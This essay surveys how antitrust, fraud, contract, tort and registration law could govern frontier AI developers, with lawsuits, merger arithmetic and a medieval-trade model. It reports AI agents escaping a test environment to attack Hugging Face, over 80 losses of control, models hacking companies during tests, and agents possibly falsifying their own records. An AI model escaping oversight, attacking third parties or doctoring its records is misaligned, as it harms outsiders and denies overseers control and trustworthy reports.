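# Antitrust, fraud, contract and other existing law as models for governing frontier AI developers

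## What does it mean to govern AI developers by borrowing existing law?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions or work for hours as "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer. Only a few such companies exist. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that names three in the United States: Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislatures have written few rules specifically for these companies, but plenty of existing law applies to them because they sell services, sign contracts, make claims to customers and can injure strangers, all of which courts dealt with long before computers existed.

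Governing AI developers by borrowing existing law can mean enforcing that law as it stands or using antitrust, fraud or accident law as a model for new statutes. People who propose this want to address four problems: concentrated economic power, false or missing information, accidents and misuse that hurt outsiders, and private power over public matters.

### The four problems

A firm has market power when it can profitably raise prices or lower quality. With so few frontier developers, smaller companies worry about depending on them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 startups, investors and growing companies launched the Little Tech Association in July 2026 to lobby for stronger competition policy. The members have an obvious interest in the outcome, and a court would want proof that an AI developer has market power.

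One problem in governing AI developers is that they have most of the information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, observes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Customers, regulators and the public therefore rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish about their own models, and this information may be wrong or leave out something important.

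Developers can also harm people who never dealt with them. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, made the same complaint when he sued OpenAI, objecting in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". Misuse raises the same problem, except that a customer uses the model to do the damage.

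The fourth problem, private power over public matters, is harder to define. OpenAI has published principles on how governments, armies and security forces may use its models, including that it will not support mass domestic surveillance. Many people would welcome that rule, but Lau and colleagues point out that the principles are not legally binding and that OpenAI says their implementation may change. For now, a company is deciding a question that would normally go to a parliament or a court.

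### Five bodies of law

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, protects competition between firms. It forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, forbids a dominant firm from shutting out rivals by improper means, and lets governments stop mergers that would leave buyers with too little choice. Two bakers who agree to charge the same price for a loaf break this law, even if the price is fair.

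A person commits fraud when they knowingly make a false statement and someone else loses money by relying on it. The statement must be about something material, meaning something that would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The usual example is a seller who winds back a car's odometer. Consumer protection statutes go further by letting the state act against misleading sales claims, often without proof that the seller meant to lie.

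Contract law makes promises enforceable when they are made in exchange for something. If a roofer takes the money and leaves half the roof bare, the homeowner can recover the cost of hiring someone else to finish. A neighbour whose ceiling gets wet as a result generally has no claim under that contract, because only the parties and anyone they meant to benefit can enforce it.

Intellectual property law lets people control the use of certain things they have created. Patents cover inventions, copyright covers books, pictures and software, trademarks cover brand names, and trade secret law covers valuable information that a firm keeps confidential. For example, a wedding photographer who owns the copyright in the pictures can stop a magazine from printing them without permission.

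Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause to others, whether or not they had a contract. Usually the injured person must prove negligence, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have and that this caused the injury. For example, a grocer who leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon has to pay a customer who slips on it and breaks a hip. For a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, the defendant has to pay even after taking every reasonable care.

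Regulation of public utilities, banks and brokers also serves as a model for AI rules, but in these fields a specialist agency does much of the work that judges do in the others.

### Applying, stretching and copying

Someone who recommends fraud law for AI developers could mean three different things. Suppose a developer announces that it tests every new model in a sealed environment under constant monitoring, when in fact the environment is not fully sealed and goes unmonitored much of the time.

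An attorney general could apply existing law to AI developers without changing it. California's unfair competition statute prohibits misleading business practices in any trade, and a judge can decide whether a claim about testing was misleading without deciding anything about AI in general. The state has taken this approach against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company told the public its test sessions were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Florida is suing OpenAI on a similar theory over claims that ChatGPT was safe. These are allegations so far. This approach is limited because a developer that publishes nothing about its testing has made no claim that a state could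 challenge as misleading.

Now suppose the developer made its claim only in a technical document that no customer read, or accurately described its successful tests but didn't mention the failures. A lawyer could still argue that the public was misled, but a judge who agreed would be stretching the law's old wording to cover new facts. The other half of California's suit, which calls the risky testing a public nuisance, may also require some stretching. Public nuisance is a very old part of tort law, and its classic cases involve blocked roads and foul smoke. American courts disagree about how far it extends. A California appeal court accepted it in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in 2021 against an opioid manufacturer.

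Agencies, like judges, stretch existing law, and not always in ways that safety advocates would choose. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, published a proposed policy statement. According to Lau and colleagues, the FTC warned that a company could break that ban by designing a chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs. The agency also suggested that following Colorado's law against AI discrimination might expose a company to federal liability. After an election, new officials can interpret the same law differently.

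The remaining option is to use an old body of law as a template for new rules. A legislature could, for example, require every frontier developer to publish an account of its testing and punish false statements in the account, whether or not anybody relied on them or lost money. Such a statute would take the idea of punishing falsehood from fraud law, but it would drop the requirement of reliance, which would have defeated most outsiders' claims, and add a duty to disclose. Legislators can also copy a standard of conduct. Stan describes a draft bill by senators that would put AI developers under a duty of care, an idea from tort law, and make them design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. Legislators can copy an institution too. Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog for AI models patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory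 Authority, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers.

In practice, the line between applying existing law and stretching it is blurry, and the two sides in a lawsuit will usually draw it in different places. A copyright case against Anthropic involved both. Authors sued the company in 2024 for training its Claude chatbot on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 the judge held that storing pirated copies was not fair use, which was a straightforward application of the law. The judge also held that training a model on the books was fair use, which meant deciding how an old exception fits a use Congress did not foresee. The case settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books.

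Copying existing law requires a legislative majority, and in the United States the states have moved first. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws for frontier developers, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July 2026, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the other two. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the compliance site AI Law Tracker. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute, but the three states have prepared for one by letting developers meet certain state duties through federal standards that state officials accept as equivalent or stricter (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier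 AI Laws*, 2026). House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, in July. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). An earlier bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate talks on the duty of care had stalled by the end of September, with any committee vote left until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At the state level, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

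### Before or after the harm, and by whose hand

A person has to satisfy an ex ante rule before acting, as a driver has to pass a test before driving alone. An ex post rule takes effect after harm has happened, as when the driver pays for a crash. Contract, fraud and tort law work mostly ex post. Antitrust is mixed, since agencies review large mergers before they close but pursue price-fixing afterwards. Lawmakers can borrow a rule without keeping its timing. The Senate draft takes its duty of care from tort law, which mostly applies after an injury, but it also lets the government block the release of a model it judges unsafe. A developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

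Ex post rules let a court decide after it knows what went wrong, whereas an official who must approve a model in advance has to predict what will go wrong and may be mistaken. Ziosi calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments that respond too early may lock in policies that do not work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reporting duties are a partial way out because they produce evidence without yet forbidding anything. Another is an informal arrangement, such as the one OpenAI made in the summer of 2026. At the administration's request, it held its GPT-5.6 models to a limited preview for about two weeks while government staff ran more safety tests before release. The law did not require OpenAI to wait, and a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted".

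Rules also differ in who enforces them. In private enforcement, the injured party sues, usually for money, as book authors did against Anthropic. Private plaintiffs know their own losses and don't need a politician's approval to sue, but they must normally show that they were injured themselves, and a small loss is seldom worth a lawyer's fee unless thousands of people can join in one case. In public enforcement, a government body such as the FTC or a state attorney general's office brings the case. These bodies can act for the public and subpoena documents before filing suit, but their budgets are limited and politics influences which cases they choose. American antitrust law uses both kinds, while contract law relies almost entirely on private enforcement.

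### Five questions for any regime

Whether a body of law suits AI developers, as it stands or as a template, depends largely on the answers to five practical questions:

1. Who can see the harm?
2. Who can sue, or act in some other way?
3. Does the action come in time?
4. Can the defendant pay?
5. What evidence does it take?

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test case. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. As the developer, OpenAI should have been best placed to notice both the damage and its cause. It has since told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, which an outsider who suffered no visible damage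 could hardly have counted.

Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, could sue in tort. A hospital that merely feels less safe online than it did in June probably could not, because courts rarely award damages for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. The attorney general can act on behalf of both.

He acted in November, after the attack in July, which had lasted about two and a half days. That delay is short for litigation, and an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could still make the next round of tests safer. Late compensation is better than none for a stolen database, but it would be worth very little after the "irreversible loss of control" that current and former OpenAI employees, quoted in the complaint, consider a meaningful risk.

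A developer's ability to pay also limits what the threat of damages can do. Anthropic could pay the authors $1.5 billion to settle, but a disaster caused by an AI system might cost more than everything its developer owns. Because a company cannot lose more than its assets, the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against losses beyond that amount.

A fraud claim depends on what the company knew, and a negligence claim depends on what it did and whether that caused the injury. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A private plaintiff, who has no subpoena power before filing suit, would start with less. This is a practical argument for statutes that make developers keep test records and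 report incidents, because some of the evidence would then exist, in a form officials can demand, before anyone goes to court.

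## What do laws such as contract and antitrust do for ordinary markets?

Ordinary markets depend on compulsory records. A bank will lend against a house because a land register shows who owns it. A supplier will give a company thirty days to pay partly because the company register lists an address where the supplier can serve a lawsuit. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, uses the term "legal infrastructure" for the laws, registers, courts and procedures that let people make and enforce other rules. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the debate about AI has focused on which rules developers should follow and has taken this infrastructure for granted.

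A furniture maker who orders timber depends on several kinds of law at once. Under property law, the sawmill's wood becomes the maker's, and no previous owner can take it back. Contract law lets the maker order in March for delivery in June. The maker can look up the sawmill in the company register, and a court can make the sawmill pay if the timber never arrives. Antitrust law keeps the sawmills competing. Without it, the other laws would still work, but often for the sawmills' benefit. In 1897, Germany's highest court enforced a cartel agreement among wood-pulp makers against one of its own members, as it would have enforced any other contract.

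### How a record can keep strangers honest

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a model of medieval trade to explain why merchants need such institutions. It covers how traders from distant cities could trust each other at the Champagne fairs, the major international markets of twelfth- and thirteenth-century France, where a trader who cheated could simply go home.

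They treat each deal as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by cheating, although both would be better off if both were honest than if both cheated. In one of their worked cases, with the payoffs converted into silver pennies, an honest deal earns each merchant 100. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns 300, and the partner loses, say, 150. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

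Two merchants who expect to keep dealing with each other can escape this trap, because cheating now would lose them future business. Strangers can escape it too if they learn who has cheated, because the next merchant will punish the cheat. In a large market, though, most people don't hear who has cheated. Milgrom and colleagues prove that if no two merchants ever meet twice, and none knows anything about a partner's past, they all cheat every time.

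Their remedy is a "law merchant", a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to do anything. Each deal then goes through six steps:

1. Before trading, a merchant can pay the judge to check whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating can appeal to the judge, at some cost, but only after having paid for the check in step 1.
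4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and merchants who check the record refuse to trade with that person.

Merchants bother to check because anyone who skips it cannot appeal and so makes an easy victim. With an honest deal worth 100 pennies, everybody's best course is to be honest, to appeal when cheated and to pay what the judge orders if

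(100 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 100) and f(C)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Cost of the check | 50 |
| C | Cost of an appeal | 100 |
| α | Earnings from cheating an honest partner | 300 |
| δ | Worth today of one penny earned at the next deal | 0.8 |
| J | Damages that the victim receives | 100 |
| f | What it costs a cheat to hand over a given sum | Twice the sum |

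The cost f is high because a merchant may have to sell land or goods in a hurry to raise the money. The left side of the formula is the value of future honest trade. A merchant nets 50 on each deal after paying for the check, so all future deals together are worth 50 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 200. Damages of 100 cost the cheat 200, which cancels the extra 200 from cheating and equals the value of the future trade that a merchant would lose by refusing to pay. The damages also cover the 100 that the victim spent on the appeal, so honesty just barely holds.

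If merchants come to the fair less often, so that a penny from the next deal is worth only 0.75 of a penny today, a cheat's future trade is worth 150, and he will leave town rather than pay the 200 the judge orders. The judge can't fix this by ordering a smaller payment, because cheating would then be profitable.

The damages in this example deter cheating but do not fully compensate the victim. After a successful appeal, the victim has still lost 150 on the deal, and the formula does not include the victim's loss.

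A corrupt judge might also threaten to report falsely that an honest merchant has an unpaid judgment unless the merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that if the gain from cheating is not too large, merchants will refuse to pay, so the judge will only lose business by trying. With the numbers above, the gain is too large, and a merchant would do better to pay any bribe below 50, cheat the next partner and never come back.

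The story is doubtful as history. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and found public courts in the role that the model gives to private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts. From the 1170s they also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The threat of exclusion from the market was therefore real, but it came from a ruler. The model still explains well how information supports trust, but it is poor evidence that traders can manage without a state. Milgrom and colleagues also describe how states eventually took over. Officials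 who can seize a cheat's property save merchants the expense of checking on each other before every deal.

### Why governments know so little about AI models

The people who applied the law merchant could find out what had happened in a disputed deal. Hadfield thinks governments are much worse placed to find out about AI models.

Carmakers keep secrets too, but a regulator can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, using physics and engineering that anybody can study. Many other inventors hold patents, which require them to publish how their inventions work. AI developers protect their most advanced models with trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements. Academic researchers can't afford to build copies to experiment on, and no established science predicts what a new model will be able to do. Outsiders can question a finished model, but they can't tell from its answers how the company trained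 it or whether the company changed it a week later. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that downloadable models are poor guides to the most advanced ones because they are smaller and less capable. That point is weaker now that the best downloadable models trail the leading ones by months, though their developers often keep the training data and methods secret.

American agencies register cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings. Hadfield found no American registration scheme specifically for AI. Laws in California, New York and Illinois serve some of the same purposes through safety frameworks and incident reports, but she wants something more basic, a list of which models exist and who is responsible for them.

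### A register of models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed such a list, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out a detailed design.

A developer would have to register any model above a certain threshold before releasing it. Hadfield and colleagues suggested a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, because officials knew least about models beyond that point, whether or not they were dangerous. The developer would report the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. McKernon and colleagues would also require developers to describe their security and how they monitor the model after release, and to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Developers would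 not have to hand over the model itself, run any particular test or meet any standard.

Most of this would go to the government in confidence, as tax returns do. The public would see a searchable list of registered models, each with its own identifier.

Customers would do much of the enforcing. Using an unregistered model above the threshold would be illegal, so a company buying AI services would first have to check that the model was registered, much as banks check who is opening an account and American employers can check that a new hire may legally work. McKernon and colleagues would aim this duty mainly at businesses, since prosecuting every chatbot user would waste public money. They would also fine developers who failed to register, usually by a percentage of turnover. A foreign developer would have to register too or lose its business customers in the country.

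Once buyers have to check that a model is registered, officials can take it off the market by suspending its registration. Suppose one developer reports that its new model can help design a dangerous virus, and officials suspect that a rival's model can too, although the rival has never tested for it. They could suspend the rival's registration while they investigate. If customers' software checked the register every time it called the model, as Hadfield suggests it might, the model would drop out of commercial use almost immediately.

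This power is hard to reconcile with McKernon and colleagues' firm claim that a register should not involve licensing. If nobody may use an unregistered model and officials may suspend a registration, the developer needs their continuing consent, which is most of what a licence is. A statute would have to define the risk that justifies suspension and give the developer a quick way to appeal.

The American government did something similar in June 2026 without a register. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, reports that an export control directive of 12 June effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. According to the memo, no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. An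 executive order the same month invited developers to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators, and a Hoover Institution paper notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Federal officials can therefore suspend access to a model, but they have no compulsory register to help them decide when to do so.

Other scholars doubt that a register would work well. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing and finds difficulties with all four. Stanford HAI's brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing might need a new agency and could leave the market to a few rich companies. It says many of these concerns also apply to registration. Cuéllar co-wrote both the 2023 proposal and the 2024 article. Hadfield's own history of registration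 includes medieval guilds, whose charters gave their members exclusive rights to a trade.

Licences seem more dangerous to small companies than a short form required only for the largest models. Feasibility is a more serious worry, because the government would need staff who can understand the filings and spot what a developer has left out. The registers that McKernon and colleagues found in 2024 offer little guidance on this, since China's collected basic details and a self-assessment, and the European Union's register of high-risk systems was mainly a contact list.

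### A register of agents

AI agents raise a further problem because they can make deals. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested testing an agent by telling it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that succeeded might order stock, rent warehouse space and hire people. If it ordered 5,000 lamps and nobody paid, the manufacturer could try to sue whoever deployed the agent, but would first have to find out who that was.

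Companies once posed the same difficulty, so the law now makes each company name someone at a known address to accept legal papers on its behalf. Hadfield would give AI agents a similar public and lasting identity. People who deal with an agent would have to check its registration, and officials could revoke the registration if the agent broke the rules.

Legislators would still have to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. They could hold the user or the developer liable for everything the agent does. But as Hadfield and Koh point out, courts rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control, and a user who tells an agent to make a million dollars can't foresee much of what it will do. Alternatively, legislators could make the agent a legal person, like a company, able to own property, sue and be sued. It would then need its own money or insurance. Otherwise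 it couldn't pay a judgment against it, and users would have a reason to put their riskiest business through agents with little money.

Lasting identities matter because the law merchant's blacklist works only if a cheat cannot return under another name. People can easily copy or rename software, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records. Private companies could run identity schemes for agents, but Hadfield notes that these can manage relations only among their own members and the parties to a deal. A stranger harmed by an agent would need a public scheme.

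### Can markets discipline AI developers already?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, have more confidence in the businesses that insure, audit, buy from and invest in AI companies. An insurer can charge a careless company more. An auditor can verify claims that customers cannot check. A large buyer can write safety requirements into its contracts, as the American military does with its suppliers. Investors investigate a company before putting money in (due diligence) and can decline to invest if they find problems.

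Tomei and colleagues express the incentive in a formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

A company can value an AI system at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return it expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank is choosing between two systems. A powerful but erratic one should earn $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $4 million, while a steadier one should earn $8 million, with a standard deviation of $1 million. If λ is 1.5, the erratic system is worth 10 − 6 = $4 million to the bank and the steadier one 8 − 1.5 = $6.5 million. The bank therefore buys the steadier system, which gives developers a reason to build more like it.

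Their evidence comes from case studies in other industries. The video-call company Zoom hired outside security firms during the pandemic, after its weak encryption had damaged confidence, and later introduced end-to-end encryption. BP is a less convincing example. Its investors pressed for better disclosure after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico and cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements. Those investors would have had much less to worry about without laws that made BP pay.

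Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone cannot protect the public. They argue that all four kinds of business need standardised disclosures, because an insurer or investor can't compare companies that each describe risk in their own way. They cite green investment funds, where inconsistent measures have encouraged companies to look sustainable without changing much. Developers could agree on a standard among themselves, but a developer with bad results would have good reason not to join, so a statute would probably have to require the disclosures and punish false ones.

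Hadfield's register would collect much of the same information, but it would not directly help insurers or investors because she would keep the filings confidential. A legislature that wanted both officials and markets to scrutinise developers would need to require a public report as well as a confidential one.

### Outsiders, and firms too strong to boycott

The return in Tomei and colleagues' formula is private, and they acknowledge that it omits costs to other people unless someone adds them. The law merchant model also omits these costs. Suppose a merchant buys cloth from a dyer whose waste ruins a village's well. Both earn their 100 pennies and neither cheats, so the judge has nothing to record against them. The villagers lose 500 pennies but can't appeal, because only a merchant who paid for a check may appeal. If the judge makes trade safer, the dyer sells more cloth and pollutes the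 well more.

A developer and its customer can both honor their contract while the customer uses the model to rob someone else. Contract law protects the sale, but the victim has to rely on tort law, criminal law or regulation.

The two registers would show some outsiders whom to sue, but they would have done little for Hugging Face. Under the proposals, a developer would have to register a model only before releasing it, and the agents in that attack ran on experimental models. During a test, there is also no buyer who could refuse an unregistered model. And an escaped agent would be unlikely to show its identification.

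A company may also have too much to gain from breaking its word. In the medieval example, a cheat can lose at most 200 pennies' worth of future trade, so a fraud that brings in an extra 300 is still profitable. A developer might be in that position if it expected a shortcut on safety to win it a lead worth more than all its present contracts. A developer close to bankruptcy might be too, because it has little future trade to lose. A court can deter more strongly by seizing property, but only up to the value of what the company owns.

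Boycotts also require somebody else to trade with. Merchants at the fairs could refuse to deal with a dishonest cloth seller because other people sold cloth. A hospital that has built its systems around one developer's model may find it easier to put up with a broken promise than to switch, especially if only two or three companies offer anything as good. A more accurate record of the developer's past conduct would not help the hospital much without another supplier to turn to, and antitrust law is the part of market law that is supposed to keep rival suppliers available.

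## Can antitrust law limit the power of the leading AI developers?

A hospital that relies on one AI developer has reason to worry if that developer drives its rivals out of business or buys them. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market, and the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

### Monopolies

It is legal for a company to become a monopolist by offering a better product, and in the United States it may then charge whatever customers will pay. To win a monopolization case, the government or a rival that has lost business must prove that the company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by shutting rivals out rather than by serving customers better. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that Microsoft had done this, partly by making it hard for computer makers to promote rival web browsers on Windows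 machines.

American courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market. If four AI developers each had a quarter of the market, the ban on monopolization would hardly restrict them, however high their prices. European law is a little broader. It forbids a "dominant" company to abuse its position, which can include charging unfair prices, and the European Commission has treated a company with about 40% of a market as dominant.

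These shares depend on how the market is defined. The usual test is to imagine that one company controls every product in the proposed market and raises prices by about 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to other products, the definition is too narrow and should include those products. For AI, the result may depend on the use. A software company that needs an agent to work alone for a day might pay the extra 5%, while a shop that uses AI to write product descriptions could switch to a free downloadable model.

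Markets can also change during a lawsuit. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 for monopolising personal social networking. A judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025, finding that TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta's apps.

### Mergers and the concentration index

Officials can stop a merger before it does any damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains that companies planning a large deal must notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait, so officials can object before the companies combine. The law's $50 million threshold, after adjustment, is $133.9 million in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Merger Rules Updated*.

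To measure concentration, officials use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal companies scores 100. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab.

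The agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the market concentration index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. ION Analytics reported that the 1,800 level could catch a merger that turns six equal companies into five, a kind of merger that officials had rarely challenged outside the energy sector. The Global Legal Post notes that the second Trump administration has kept the guidelines. They do not bind judges, and companies can rebut the presumption with evidence that competition would survive. Still, Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts cite them most prominently for this presumption, which earlier editions also contained.

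Suppose four developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, make all the frontier models, and Cedar wants to buy Dogwood. Ten smaller developers sell models that are nearly as good.

| | Market: frontier models only | Market: all advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | 20% |
| Birch | 30% | 15% |
| Cedar | 20% | 10% |
| Dogwood | 10% | 5% |
| Ten smaller developers | Not included | 5% each |
| Index before the merger | 3,000 | 1,000 |
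| Rise | 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 | 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 |
| Index after the merger | 3,400 | 1,100 |

The merger is presumptively illegal in the narrow market but far below the limit in the wide one, so the lawyers would spend much of the case arguing about whether customers see the smaller developers' models as substitutes. They would also argue about whether to measure market share by usage or revenue, because a free model that thousands of companies run on their own computers may be used heavily but earn its developer almost nothing.

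### From conduct orders to break-ups

A court that finds an antitrust violation can order the company to change its conduct. In September 2025, a judge who had found that Google monopolised internet search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

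Courts can also break up a company, though they rarely do. Standard Oil became 34 companies after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a government suit. A trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court threw out the order in 2001, even though it found the company liable.

The easiest way to break up an AI company would be to separate its businesses, for example by splitting a cloud company from the model developer it owns. Stucke and Ezrachi suggest in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that authorities may need to explore such separations more often. A developer with one main model would be harder to divide, because both successors would need a copy of the model. The split would immediately create a new competitor, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal the model from.

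### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Antitrust law works best where competition can survive once a company stops obstructing it. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply everybody more cheaply than two could, so competition tends to collapse or waste money. A second set of water pipes under every street is the usual example. Economists write the condition as

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of supplying a given quantity and two companies would supply Q₁ and Q₂.

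Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Training such a model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls with every customer. Chips, data and skilled researchers are also scarce. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

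*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) examines the whole AI supply chain, which it divides into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. There are many applications, but they depend on the other three layers, which are much more concentrated. For example, when the paper was written, ChatGPT used an OpenAI model that ran in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

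Stucke and Ezrachi cite an estimate that Nvidia supplied 80% of specialised AI chips in 2024. They worry that a company can use its power in one business to gain power in another. A cloud company might be a start-up's supplier, investor and competitor at once. A developer that supplies the model for a language-learning app could release its own app and then give its customer a slower or weaker version of the model. Some developers also barred customers by contract from using a model's answers to train a competing model.

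*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes that AI models are a natural monopoly. It estimates that a developer might spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users' questions, and take in more than $10 billion. A single company could then serve everyone for $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and shared the customers would spend $7 billion. This meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, because one company can serve the market for less than two can. But the second model adds only a sixth to the total cost, and customers may well gain more than that from having a choice. The argument depends on how large training costs are compared with the market, and both are growing.

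Goldstein and Salib's main evidence is that other developers quickly catch up with the leader. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib expect rivals to keep catching up because training methods keep improving and because large increases in computing power bring only modest gains in performance.

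In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are still only months behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, first among them in early December. But developers behind the leaders don't have to release their models for download, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without doing so. They also need chips, so their ability to compete depends partly on American trade policy. An American rule that took effect in November requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects to take twice as long between major releases if it loses all of that computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times,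 2026).

Prices have fallen too. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) in January 2025, and that its better successor cost $1.25 that August. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Lower prices are good for customers, but they are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fell 13-fold could cut its prices tenfold and still earn a higher profit margin than before. To tell whether competition lowered prices, officials would need to know the developers' costs, which are mostly secret.

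The two sides also disagree about users' data. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a loop in which a popular model collects more data, improves and becomes more popular still. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so good practice problems matter more than records of old conversations. They accept that user data could become important again for work that a model has to learn on the job, such as an electrician's. Agents that work inside customers' businesses may already produce some such data.

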